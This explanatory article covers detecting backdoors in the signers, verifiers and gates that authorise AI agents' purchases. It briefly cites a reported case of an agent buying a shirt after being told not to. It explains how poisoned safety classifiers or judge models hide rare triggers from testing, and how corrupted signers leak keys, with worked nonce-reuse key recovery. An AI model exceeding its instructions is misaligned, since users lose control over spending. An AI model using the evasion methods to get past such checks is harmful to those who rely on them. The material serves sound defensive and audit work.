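# Detecting backdoors and tampering in components that sign, verify or authorise actions in systems containing AI

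## What these components do and what it means to corrupt them

AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that act in other systems on someone's behalf, such as by buying goods, moving money, editing files or releasing software. Operators seldom let an agent's output take effect unchecked, and a few small components stand between what the agent proposes and what happens. A *signer* holds a secret key and produces digital signatures on messages or actions. A *verifier* accepts or rejects a signature using public information only. A *gate* approves or blocks a proposed action. A *learned gate* is a gate whose decision comes from a trained model, such as a safety classifier or a language model used as a judge.

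These components are worth corrupting because the rest of the system relies on them. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone planted in a component and that appears only on chosen inputs. A *trigger* is an input, or a property of an input, that activates the backdoor. When no trigger is present, a backdoored component can work correctly and so pass ordinary tests.

### An agent that buys things

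For example, a company might use a purchasing agent to order office equipment. An employee asks it to buy a replacement for a broken monitor from one approved shop for no more than $200. The order then goes through five steps.

1. The agent finds a monitor at $199 and proposes a payment, giving the payee, the amount, the item and a short reason.
2. A learned gate takes in the employee's request together with the proposal and outputs whether the purchase fits the request.
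3. A rule-based gate compares the payee with the list of approved shops and the amount with the limit.
4. The signer, which holds the company's secret key, signs the order.
5. The bank's verifier checks the signature against the matching public key, and the bank pays only if the check succeeds.

Every component after the agent can be corrupted while the invoices still look normal. The signer could leak its secret key through valid signatures. The verifier could accept forged orders from one party. The rule-based gate could fail to apply the limit to one payee, and the learned gate could approve anything related to a certain topic if somebody tampered with its training examples.

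Companies have begun to use signed authorisations of this sort. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced in April that it would develop standards for payments by agents, starting from two contributed designs, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The version of AP2 that Google released with the donation lets an agent pay while the user is away. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase, in which an agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions the consumer had recorded beforehand, and a pilot in Singapore, in which an agent bought digital services within limits a business had set. There is no single scheme yet, and Visa, Mastercard and Ant International each have their own protocol, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. The US standards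 institute NIST is still looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents and establishing who delegated what to them, as Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reported from the Authenticate 2026 conference.

AP2 is a useful model because its documents specify who signs and who checks. It expresses permission as a *mandate*, a signed digital record of what a user allows. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a Checkout Mandate covers what the user wants to buy and a Payment Mandate covers how the user wants to pay. Each starts *open*, as a set of limits, and becomes *closed* once there is a specific order to approve.

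AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent makes a purchase while the user is absent. The agent first drafts limits on the purchase. A trusted screen, which must not run on a language model, shows the limits to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar method. They are then signed with the user's key or, in one variant, the agent provider's key. The signed limits include the agent's public key, which ties the permission to that agent. Later, when the user is absent, the agent fills a basket, the shop signs the resulting order, and the agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for exactly that order. The shop and the payment companies then check the signatures and compare the order with the limits.

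The sample data in AP2's *Payment Mandate* closely match the monitor example. The open mandate names one shop and a maximum of 20,000 cents, and it expires after an hour. The closed mandate, signed with the agent's key thirteen seconds later, pays that shop 19,900 cents. Other rules can cap a running budget, restrict the payment card or set a range of dates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all such validation to happen in deterministic code (code that always gives the same answer to the same input), even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to handle its messages.

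AP2 therefore corresponds to the last three steps of the example, and the learned gate in the second step is an addition. The gate is there because something has to connect the limits with what the user actually said. AP2 leaves the agent to draft the mandates and treats the details as out of scope. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) illustrates the problem with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway, using an access token that the user may have approved weeks before. The retailer sees a usable token, the payment service sees a charge, and the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider, so each company can verify only its own part. Turning the user's sentence into limits, or comparing it with the purchase, requires something that can process language, which in practice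 means a model.

### Hashes, signatures and classifiers

A *hash function* maps data of any length to a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the default in AP2, produces 256 bits. It is collision resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the data. A closed Payment Mandate contains the hash of the shop's signed order, which stops anyone from applying a permission for the monitor to an order for something else. An administrator can also use a hash to check that an installed program is the file its maker published.

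A *digital signature scheme* consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a pair of keys, a secret signing key *sk* and a public verification key *vk*. Signing takes the secret key and a message *m* and returns a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns true or false. Honest signatures always pass:

Vfy(*vk*, *m*, Sign(*sk*, *m*)) = true.

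*Public-Algorithm Substitution Attacks* (Bellare, Riepel and Shea, 2025) defines the strong form of signature security through a game. The attacker receives the public key and may request signatures on as many messages as they like. They win by producing a message-signature pair that passes verification and is not among the pairs they received. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no feasible attacker wins with more than negligible probability. This definition assumes that the machines involved run the real Sign and Vfy algorithms. If someone replaces either with other code, the guarantee no longer applies to what the machine does.

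A *classifier* is a function that sorts inputs into classes, and a yes-or-no gate is a classifier with two classes. Nobody can write by hand the rule for "does this purchase fit the request?", so a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which may number in the billions, until its outputs mostly agree with labelled examples. Developers usually measure the model's success by its accuracy on new examples from the same source.

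Testers of any of these components have either *black-box* access, which lets them submit inputs and see outputs, or *white-box* access, which also gives them the full code or weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses both terms to describe the access of the person looking for a backdoor. A backdoor is *undetectable* if no test of a stated kind can tell the corrupted component from an uncorrupted one, except with a stated small advantage. A backdoor that is undetectable to black-box testers may therefore be obvious to anyone who can read the code or weights.

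### Faults, tampering and makers' backdoors

Three different histories can lie behind a component that gives wrong answers, and they call for different checks.

An accidental fault is one that nobody planted. AP2 could lead a programmer to introduce one, because it defines the amount limit as a whole number of cents, while a short sample beside the definition sets the maximum to 100.50, which looks like dollars. A programmer who took the limit to be in dollars could build a gate that lets $20,000 through under a $200 cap. Nothing conceals this error, and a single test order for $201 would expose it. Some accidental faults occur much more rarely and survive for years, but nobody chose the inputs that trigger them to avoid detection in testing.

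Tampering after delivery means replacing a component that was originally honest. Bellare and colleagues model it as a swap of the prescribed function for a subverted one, for example through a malicious update to a cryptographic library, after which applications keep calling the function as if it were unchanged. This is called *algorithm substitution* when the target is a cryptographic algorithm. They cite the xz backdoor, which came to light in March 2024, as evidence that such substitutions are a realistic danger. The defender has the advantage that an honest original exists, so comparing hashes can reveal the swap. Running the two versions side by side can also reveal it, if the testers happen on an input where they differ.

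A backdoor planted by the maker removes that advantage, because the published file already contains the backdoor and its hash matches the installed file. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a dishonest provider. The bank tests the classifier on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the provider has kept a way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, and could sell this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service. The company that bought its learned gate from a vendor is in the same position as the bank, with payment proposals in place of loan applications.

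Poisoning means planting a backdoor through corrupted training examples. The maker of a poisoned judge or safety classifier may be innocent, but for detection, poisoning belongs with makers' backdoors because the original is already corrupted and there is no clean copy to compare it with.

Cryptographic algorithms usually have a public specification, so an auditor can write a second implementation from it and compare its outputs with those of the vendor's code. This makes it harder for a dishonest vendor to hide a backdoor. A learned gate has no such specification, so its vendor faces no similar check.

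### What random testing can find

The obvious check on any component is to try it on random inputs and see whether the answers are right. How well this works depends almost entirely on how rare the trigger is. Let *p* be the probability that one random test input activates the backdoor. One test misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

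1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of a hit, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must equal 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the tester needs about 3/*p* tests.

| Trigger density *p* | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at 1,000 tests a second | Chance that 3,000 tests hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | about 3,000 | 3 seconds | 95% |
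| one in a million | about 3 million | 50 minutes | 0.3% |
| one in 2¹²⁸ | about 10³⁹ | about 3 × 10²⁸ years | about 10⁻³⁵ |

The case in the last row is the easiest of the three to arrange, because a component only has to compare one 128-bit field of its input with a stored value. The sample mandate from AP2 contains a field of that size, a *nonce* (a value meant to be used only once), where an odd-looking number would not attract attention. Faster computers would not make a search of this length practical.

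Anyone planting a backdoor also has good reason to make it rare. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoor can be undetectable only if backdoored inputs have vanishing density in the ordinary data, because otherwise a plain accuracy test would reveal it. The density *p* is the chance that a tester hits the backdoor with a random input. A low *p* doesn't hinder the attacker, who knows the trigger and can submit it on the first try.

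By the same arithmetic, if 3,000 random tests find nothing wrong, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that triggers make up less than about one in a thousand of the inputs the tests were drawn from. The figure does not cover other kinds of input, so if every test order was for stationery, it gives no assurance about a trigger that is an order for chemicals.

### Right on every input, or right on most

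The formula counts hits, and a hit helps only if the tester can see that the answer was wrong. This is straightforward for three of the four components in the example, because the specification determines the correct answer for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. An amount of 19,900 cents is within a limit of 20,000 and an amount of 20,100 is not. A signature either satisfies the verification equation or fails it. Signing is slightly more complicated because common schemes draw a fresh random number each time, so one order has many valid signatures. Anyone with the public key can still check whether a given signature is valid, though this check doesn't show whether the signer chose it honestly. For functions like these, even one wrong answer in a billion proves that something is broken.

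Suppose the learned gate has no backdoor and errs on 1% of ordinary proposals, which would be a good record. A run of 3,000 tests yields about 30 wrong answers, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about five. If the gate also has a backdoor with a trigger density of one in a thousand, the tests hit it about three times, as the formula predicts. The tester then sees about 33 errors instead of 30, and nothing distinguishes the three caused by the backdoor from the rest.

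A disagreement between a learned gate and a second copy doesn't prove tampering either, because two gates that haven't been tampered with will disagree on some proposals if they were trained on the same examples from different random starting points. Some proposals may not even have a right answer. If the agent buys the monitor together with a $15 cable, reasonable people could disagree about whether that fits the request. An exact function has a right answer for every input, so a tester can require it to be right every time, but even the makers of a learned gate expect it to be right only on most inputs.

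## Signers that leak their key through valid signatures

Most schemes allow many valid signatures on the same order, so a corrupted signer can leak the secret key to an outsider through its choice of signatures. In the monitor example, the bank would accept all of these signatures, and an outsider who collected enough of them could sign orders without the company's signer.

### The random number inside a signature

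The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) and its elliptic-curve version, ECDSA, share one signing equation. The signer holds a secret key *x* and hashes the message to a number *h*. It then draws a random *nonce* *k*, computes a number *r* from *k* and public constants, and outputs the pair (*r*, *s*), where

*s* = (*h* + *xr*)/*k* mod *q*.

Here *q* is a public prime, and dividing by *k* means multiplying by its inverse modulo *q*. An outsider who sees *h*, *r* and *s* has one equation with two unknowns, the nonce *k* and the long-term key *x*. If the outsider learns the nonce for any one signature, they can compute the key as *x* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* mod *q*.

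A signer that uses the same nonce twice reveals its secret key to everybody. *DSA Nonce Vulnerabilities* (Wei, Tian and Li, 2026) subtracts one signing equation from the other, which removes the secret key *x* and leaves the nonce *k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂) mod *q*. For example, with *p* = 47, *q* = 23, *g* = 8 and *x* = 7, the public key is 8⁷ mod 47 = 12. In plain DSA, *r* = (*gᵏ* mod *p*) mod *q*, so a signer that uses *k* = 5 for two orders produces *r* = 9 both times.

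- The first order has *h* = 4, which gives *s* = (4 + 63)/5 = 18.
- The second has *h* = 11, which gives *s* = (11 + 63)/5 = 1.

The verifier raises 8 to the power *h*/*s* and 12 to the power *r*/*s*, multiplies the results modulo 47, reduces the product modulo 23 and compares it with *r*. For the first order this is 8¹³ · 12¹², which comes to 9, and for the second it is 8¹¹ · 12⁹, which also comes to 9. Both signatures are valid. An outsider computes

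*k* = (4 − 11)/(18 − 1) = 16/17 = 5, and then *x* = (18 · 5 − 4)/9 = 17/9 = 7.

A real *q* has about 256 bits, but the attack takes the same few operations.

Nonce reuse is easy to detect because the same *k* always gives the same *r*. Honest signers with 256-bit nonces would have to produce around 2¹²⁸ signatures before a repeat became likely, so a single repeated *r* almost certainly means something is wrong. Anyone can scan a log of signatures for repeats without knowing the key. Sony's PlayStation 3 had an ECDSA fault of this kind.

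Nonces can also leak the key without repeating. Suppose the signer in the example adds one to its nonce each time, so that the second order gets *k* = 6. That order's signature becomes (2, 8), and no *r* appears twice. The outsider still has two equations in two unknowns, 18*k* = 4 + 9*x* and 8(*k* + 1) = 11 + 2*x*, and solving them again gives *k* = 5 and *x* = 7. Wei and colleagues cover any known linear relation between nonces. They also cover the case where the attacker knows only some leading bits of each nonce and needs more signatures and a lattice algorithm to find the key. A tester can look for each of these patterns, but only after thinking of it.

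A deliberate attacker can avoid patterns in the nonces altogether. The corrupted signer could compute each nonce from the message with a keyed hash function whose key the attacker also holds. The attacker can then recompute *k* and get *x* from a single signature. Even the company, which knows *x* and can work out every past nonce as *k* = (*h* + *xr*)/*s*, has no feasible test to tell these nonces from those of an uncorrupted signer. Only someone who reads the signer's code has a good chance of noticing the backdoor.

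### From suspicious devices to proofs

Adam Young and Moti Yung first described this kind of attack in 1996 and called it kleptography (Yeh, 2025, *SoK*). They were worried about sealed cryptographic devices, whose users must trust the manufacturer. In their design, the device contains the manufacturer's public key and uses it to encrypt the secret it leaks. Someone who took the device apart would learn that it leaks but couldn't read what it had leaked.

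Interest revived after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) named and formally defined the algorithm-substitution attack. They studied encryption, where the substituted algorithm should reveal the plaintext to the attacker while users can't distinguish its ciphertexts from real ones. In *Mass-surveillance without the State*, Bellare, Jaeger and Kane (2015) extended the attacks to all randomised encryption schemes and removed the need for state (memory kept from one run to the next). This made detection harder, because a stateful attack may leave a counter that a tester who can inspect or reset the component's memory could find.

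Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017) proved in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* that the general attacks amount to steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking communication. A corrupted signer can produce an honest signature, compute one bit from it with a secret keyed function, and start again if the bit isn't the one to be leaked. This takes two attempts on average. Every signature it releases came from the honest algorithm with a fresh nonce, so statistical tests on the signatures can't detect the leak.

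The method is slow, however, because sending *b* bits in one signature takes about 2ᵇ attempts. Berndt and Liśkiewicz proved a matching limit for attacks that work without knowledge of the scheme's details, which can embed only a number of bits per signature that grows with the logarithm of the security parameter (roughly, the key length). At one bit per signature, leaking a 256-bit key takes at least 256 signatures. The repeated attempts also take time, so a tester could compare the signer's speed with that of a reference implementation on the same machine. An attack designed for a particular scheme avoids both the limit and the delay. For example, the keyed nonces above reveal the whole key in one signature, with no repeated attempts.

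Berndt and Liśkiewicz also proved that no undetectable attack of this kind exists if the attacker can replace only deterministic algorithms. A deterministic algorithm has one correct output for each input, so a tester can detect any deviation by comparing the output with the correct one. The result assumes that the leak has to work for whatever messages the user signs, so it does not cover a signer that misbehaves on a single chosen message.

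### Schemes with only one valid signature

Giuseppe Ateniese, Bernardo Magri and Daniele Venturi extended the theory to signatures in 2015 and showed that a broad class of randomised schemes can leak the key even if each signature uses only one random bit. If anyone can read this bit off the signature, a corrupted signer can replace it with the next bit of the key, flipped or left unchanged according to a secret random sequence it shares with the attacker. Everyone else sees a uniformly random bit. Using less randomness therefore slows the leak but doesn't stop it.

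A *unique* signature scheme removes the signer's freedom to choose among valid signatures, because each message has exactly one. In RSA with a full-domain hash, for example, the only valid signature is the number σ for which σᵉ mod *N* equals the hash of the message, where *N* and *e* form the public key. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi proved that such schemes resist substitution as long as every output of the corrupted signer verifies. Any output that verifies is the only valid signature, so an honest signer would have produced the same one.

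Deterministic signing is easy to confuse with having only one valid signature per message, but it is a weaker property. A deterministic signer derives *k* from the message and the secret key, which makes its output repeatable, but the verifier would also accept a signature made with any other *k*. Someone with only the public key therefore can't tell whether the signer followed the rule, because checking requires recomputing the signature with the secret key.

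The condition that every output verifies matters a great deal. The 2014 work on encryption assumed an equivalent condition, that every corrupted ciphertext still decrypts, and *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering, 2015) showed that weakening it even slightly undoes the guarantee. For a signer, the corresponding attack is an input trigger. The signer behaves perfectly except on one chosen message, where it outputs its secret key in place of a signature. Random testing has almost no chance of hitting that message.

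Some protection remains if attackers can't choose what the signer signs. Bemmann, Chen and Jager report in *Subversion-Resilient Public Key Encryption with Practical Watchdogs* that the 2015 work proved unique signatures stay unforgeable under the weaker condition when the messages are random. A purchasing agent gets little benefit from this, because under AP2 the shop writes the order that the agent approves. A dishonest shop could put the trigger in a reference number and would be the first to receive the resulting signature. The company can block this attack by checking each signature before sending it out.

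### Re-randomising what comes out

Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz introduced the *reverse firewall*, a trusted component between a suspect machine and the outside world that replaces the machine's random choices with its own. For signatures, the firewall turns a valid signature into a fresh random one on the same message, which erases whatever the signer had hidden in its choice of signature. Bemmann and colleagues stress that the firewall holds no secret keys, so a dishonest firewall can't forge anything.

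Ateniese, Magri and Venturi proved that this works for signature schemes that allow such re-randomisation, provided that the firewall can shut itself down. Otherwise the signer could leak its key by sending a valid signature when the next key bit is 1 and an invalid one when it is 0, and an outsider could read the bits from which orders went through. If the firewall shuts down for good at the first invalid signature, the outsider learns only when that happened. Over a million signatures this is about 20 bits, far too few to reveal a 256-bit key. The drawback is that a single invalid signature, accidental or not, halts all purchases until somebody intervenes.

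The larger obstacle is that common schemes don't allow re-randomisation. In ECDSA, anybody can turn a valid signature into one other valid signature by replacing *s* with −*s* modulo *q*, but *r* stays the same and still depends on the signer's nonce. In strongly unforgeable schemes, a firewall without the key can't make any second valid signature on a signed message.

### Watchdogs before and during use

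In the literature, a watchdog is a tester who looks for substitution. Bemmann and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what each can see. The table applies this distinction to signers.

| Watchdog | What it sees | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The component, once, before use | Errors common enough for tests to hit | Rare triggers, and misbehaviour that starts later |
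| Online | All public messages and signatures during use | Invalid signatures and repeated values of *r* | Valid signatures with secretly chosen nonces |
| Omniscient | Public traffic plus secret keys and internal state | Any departure from a deterministic rule | Secretly chosen values where the rule calls for fresh randomness |

An offline test takes the least work, but a component with memory can defeat it by following its specification for its first million signatures or until a certain date. Bemmann and colleagues call this a time bomb and exclude it from their model, because no test that ends before the leak begins can detect it. An online watchdog doesn't have this weakness, but it has to run for as long as the signer operates.

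*Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) went further than earlier work by letting the attacker supply the key generation code as well. Its signature scheme stays unforgeable even when every algorithm in it comes from the attacker, but it needs an online watchdog. *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite* (Sherman Chow and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement with a scheme that needs only one round of black-box testing before use, even though the attacker still supplies every algorithm. The scheme builds on the full-domain hash, so the attacker can't directly choose the values that reach the signing function. A shop can choose the text of an order, but it can't easily find a text whose hash equals the trigger value, and the hashed values resemble the random ones that the watchdog tried. A backdoor in the hash function itself would defeat this protection, so the scheme includes a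 way to correct a corrupted hash.

These guarantees depend on how the software is put together. Bemmann and colleagues note that a corrupted randomised algorithm's hidden channel cannot be removed if the user treats the algorithm as a black box. Designers therefore split each algorithm into small parts, such as a source of random bits and a deterministic function that uses them, and let the watchdog test each part separately. They also have to trust the code that joins the parts and assume that no part keeps state.

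The phrase "one offline test" can mean a great deal of testing, because the theory often requires only that the watchdog have some non-negligible chance of success. Bemmann and colleagues designed an encryption scheme for which a short test is enough, because the scheme tolerates the rarer errors that the test may miss. In its simplest form, it combines, say, 128 separately generated keys and stays secure if at least one of them is sound. If the component is wrong on half or more of its random inputs, the chance that 128 tests all miss it is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If it is wrong on fewer than half, the chance that all 128 keys are unsound is also at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

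### Flaws that show in the keys

Some corrupted or faulty signers can be detected from their public keys, before they sign anything. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and nobody knows a feasible way for ordinary computers to factor a properly generated product. But if two keys share one prime, Euclid's algorithm can find it by computing the greatest common divisor of their products, without factoring either. For example, neither 91 nor 119 looks unusual, but their greatest common divisor is 7, and dividing by it gives 91 = 7 · 13 and 119 = 7 · 17. The algorithm is also practical for 2,048-bit numbers.

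In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues checked millions of keys collected from the internet for shared primes. They obtained the RSA private keys of 0.5% of the hosts that used TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. Most of the weak keys came from routers and similar devices that had generated them with too little randomness. They also recovered the DSA private keys of about 1% of the hosts running SSH, a protocol for remote login, because their signatures had insufficient randomness. Checking for shared primes requires a large collection of keys, because a weak key looks normal on its own. A key that shares no prime with the others could still have come from a generator whose output an attacker can predict.

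The ROCA flaw, which Matúš Nemec and colleagues published in 2017, can be detected from a single public key. It affected Infineon security chips that had passed security certification. A library in the chips constructed RSA primes so that their remainders modulo many small primes were always powers of 65537. Modulo 11, for example, 65537 leaves 10, and the powers of 10 modulo 11 are only 10 and 1. Every affected public key therefore leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and likewise 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37. A sound key has a 2 in 10 chance of fitting the first pattern and a 3 in 36 chance of fitting the second, or a 1 in 60 chance of fitting both. Checking a few dozen small primes takes a fraction of a second and makes a false alarm practically impossible. The structure also made the keys much easier to factor, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000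 identity cards.

A random number generator is harder to judge from its output. Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST standardised in 2006, uses two fixed points *P* and *Q* on an elliptic curve. From its secret state *t* it computes *tQ*, publishes most of the *x*-coordinate as its output, and takes the *x*-coordinate of *tP* as its next state. Someone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can reconstruct *tQ* from the output, with about 65,000 guesses at the missing bits, and multiply it by *d* to get *tP*. This gives them the next state, so they can predict all later output. If they can predict an ECDSA signer's nonces this way, they can compute its private key from a single signature.

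Such a number *d* exists for any choice of *P* and *Q*, so testing the points can't show whether anyone knows it. That depends on how the points were chosen, which the standard didn't explain. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2007, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014 after the Snowden disclosures. Cryptographers had also found a slight bias in the generator's output, but the bias was unrelated to the trapdoor and could have been fixed without removing it. Bemmann and colleagues cite news reports that one government subverted a widely used implementation and another then exploited it. In Juniper's firewalls, intruders had replaced *Q* with a different point and left the surrounding algorithm unchanged.

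The usual precaution is to derive constants from something public that leaves the designer no choice, such as the hash of a well-known sentence. Cryptographers call these "nothing up my sleeve" numbers. Russell and colleagues describe their defence, which hashes suspect values, as a formal treatment of this practice.

### The post-quantum standard

A large quantum computer could break RSA and ECDSA, so organisations are starting to move to ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. ML-DSA's counterpart to the nonce is a secret *mask* **y**, a list of polynomials with small coefficients. The signer draws **y** and releases **z** = **y** + *c***s**, where **s** is part of the secret key and *c* is a public value derived from the message and the mask. NIST warns in its *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* that the signer must never use one mask for two messages and that attackers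 must not be able to guess the mask easily. Bashiri, Geuenich and Mittmann (2026) write in *Exploiting noisy single-bit leakage in ML-DSA* that one very noisy bit of the mask per signature can be enough to recover the key, given many signatures.

*Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (Bernstein, 2026) shows that a small coding mistake can expose an ML-DSA signing key. The official software submitted to NIST in 2017 for Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, had swapped lines of code that made the mask's coefficients equal in pairs. Bernstein put an equivalent mistake into ML-DSA. Subtracting neighbouring coefficients of **z** then cancels the mask, just as subtracting two ECDSA equations cancels *x*. Each signature gives 128 linear equations in the 256 unknown coefficients of each secret polynomial, so two signatures are normally enough to recover the key. The demonstration broke 50 freshly generated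 keys in 50 attempts, each in under a second, and then forged signatures on messages of the attacker's choice.

Every signature from the faulty software was valid, so tests that sign and verify, or that check one library's signatures with another, couldn't reveal the bug however long they ran. A *known-answer test* can reveal it by replacing the random number generator with one that gives a fixed sequence, then comparing the resulting signature, byte for byte, with one from a trusted implementation. This failed in 2017 because the developers had made the second official implementation by copying and speeding up the first, so both contained the bug. Bernstein recommends generating the expected answers with a separate program written from the specification, for example in Python. NIST's validation programme also supplies known-answer vectors for ML-DSA, and a bug that corrupts every signature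 should have made any library that ran them fail.

But a saboteur can write a signer that recognises published test vectors and answers them correctly. Testers can make this harder by using fresh keys and messages. In *Fuzzing+Hardware Performance Counters-Based Detection of Algorithm Subversion Attacks on Post-Quantum Signature Schemes*, Chowdhury, Mahapatra and colleagues (2022) tried to detect corrupted code from processor events, such as cache misses, recorded while it ran. They weakened the random generators, hash functions or security parameters of four post-quantum schemes. With random inputs, about 95% of the traces from corrupted code resembled those from uncorrupted code. With inputs found by *fuzzing*, an automated search for inputs that reach unusual parts of a program, their classifier reached 98% accuracy. However, an honest verifier rejected some of the corrupted signatures,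 so an ordinary validity test would have caught those.

ML-DSA signatures can also carry a lot of hidden data. Idrassi (2026), in *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding*, modified a working library to hide 2,272 bytes in each 2,420-byte signature of the smallest version of ML-DSA, and ordinary verifiers accept these signatures. The recipient needs **s** to read the data, so this channel doesn't help an attacker get the signer's key in the first place. But an attacker who already has **s** could use the signer to smuggle out other secrets, such as other ML-DSA keys. Each key can be stored as a 32-byte seed, so one signature has room for 71 of them.

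How much an auditor can check depends on the signing mode. In both modes, the signer computes the mask from the message, a secret stored in its key and a 32-byte value called *rnd*. This value is fresh randomness in the default mode, which NIST calls *hedged*, and all zeros in the deterministic mode. Verification is the same for both, so a verifier can't tell which mode the signer used.

If the random generator fails or has a backdoor like that in Dual_EC_DRBG, hedged signing still keeps the mask unpredictable because it also uses the stored secret, although a bad generator during key generation would make the key itself insecure. Deterministic signing also survives a failed generator, but it is more exposed to deliberate glitches. An attacker who disturbs the hardware while it signs the same message twice may get two signatures with the same mask but different values of *c*, and subtracting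 one from the other reveals the key. The IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) therefore finds no reason to prefer deterministic signing. The same trade-off exists for ECDSA. An IRTF draft notes that NIST warns about glitches but accepts that deterministic signing may suit devices without good randomness.

The risk of a substituted signer is one reason to prefer deterministic mode. An auditor with a copy of the key can recompute any signature on a separate implementation, and a single differing byte shows that the signer departed from the standard. However, the second copy of the key must also be protected. In hedged mode the auditor also needs *rnd*. Recording *rnd* prevents the signer from using a mask of the attacker's choosing, but the signer can still try different values of *rnd* until the signature carries the intended bit. Taking *rnd* from a separate device would prevent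 this, but for messages hashed before signing, NIST requires the signing module to generate *rnd* itself.

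## Verifiers that accept forgeries from one party

The bank's verifier in the monitor example holds no secret key, so an attacker can't get one by corrupting it. The attacker would want it to accept their forged orders as if the company had signed them. The corrupted verifier would still have to reject everyone else's forgeries, because a bank that paid out on any forged order would soon notice.

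Bellare and colleagues call this a *public-algorithm substitution attack* because the replaced algorithm contains nothing secret. The attacker generates a key pair and hides the public key in the corrupted verifier's code. Given a company's public key *vk*, an order *m* and a signature σ, the verifier returns true if either the real Vfy(*vk*, *m*, σ) would return true or σ is the attacker's own signature on the pair (*vk*, *m*), and false otherwise. The idea came from Goldwasser and colleagues, who had put the same hidden signature check in a classifier.

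### Why tests before use fail

An attacker of this kind has three goals, and Bellare and colleagues define each one formally.

*Utility* means that the attacker can gain something from the substitution. With a corrupted verifier, the attacker can produce a signature that the verifier accepts for any public key and any message, so one corrupted verifier at the bank exposes all of the bank's customers.

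*Undetectability* here concerns black-box tests. If a coin toss decides whether a tester gets the honest or the corrupted verifier, no feasible test can identify which it is with probability noticeably better than one half.

*Exclusivity* means that only the attacker can find inputs on which the two verifiers give different answers. Anyone else must fail to find a new such input, even if they have the full code of both verifiers and can see forgeries for any keys and messages they choose.

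In an older design for corrupted hash functions, the trigger was a secret password, and the code contained only a one-way scrambled copy of it. Neither black-box tests nor reading the code would reveal the password. But as Bellare and colleagues point out, the attacker has to include the password in the input, so anyone who sees one attack can carry out the next, and the backdoor is no longer exclusive to the attacker. A signature doesn't have this weakness, because each forgery works for only one key and one order.

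Exclusivity implies undetectability. As long as the tester submits orders on which both verifiers would answer alike, the answers contain no information about which verifier is running, and the tester can only guess. To do better, they must hit an order on which the two differ, and exclusivity rules that out. Such an order would carry a valid signature from the attacker on something the attacker never signed, so finding one amounts to forging a signature. If ε is the best chance that a feasible forger has, then

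probability of a correct guess ≤ 1/2 + ε.

For a strongly unforgeable scheme, ε is negligible. The bound covers every feasible way of choosing test orders, including fuzzing and tests designed by someone who has read the code. It also covers running an honest verifier alongside the suspect one, because the tester still has to find an order on which they disagree. An auditor who reads the code may well spot the hidden check, but still can't produce an order that the check would wrongly accept.

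Unique and deterministic signature schemes, which help against corrupted signers, don't help against a corrupted verifier. A unique scheme limits what a signer can send, but a corrupted verifier accepts some signatures that don't satisfy the verification equation. Deterministic signing constrains only the honest signer, which the forger doesn't use.

The definitions don't cover timing, which could reveal the backdoor. The hidden check takes about as much computation as the real one, so verification could take roughly twice as long, and a speed comparison like the one for signers could detect this. The difference is harder to see when verification is a small part of a slower process.

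### The xz backdoor

A real attack with a similar structure came to light on 29 March 2024. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), the software engineer Andres Freund reported hidden code in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. These tools don't check signatures, but several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH, the usual program for remote login, in a way that also loaded xz's compression library. Once loaded, the hidden code ran first whenever OpenSSH called a function it uses to check RSA signatures at login.

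Ordinary logins succeeded or failed as before. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that the code reacted only to the holder of one private key. That person could place a command in the certificate presented at login, and the server would run it with full administrator rights without completing the login. Bellare and colleagues see a resemblance to their own attack, in which a signature and data chosen by the attacker also change what happens during validation.

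Freund found the backdoor by accident, while investigating why logins on some test installations were using a surprising amount of processor time. A failed login that had taken 0.299 seconds now took 0.807. The delay came from the planted code searching the program's memory at start-up, not from the hidden signature check, so a version with a faster search might have escaped notice for much longer.

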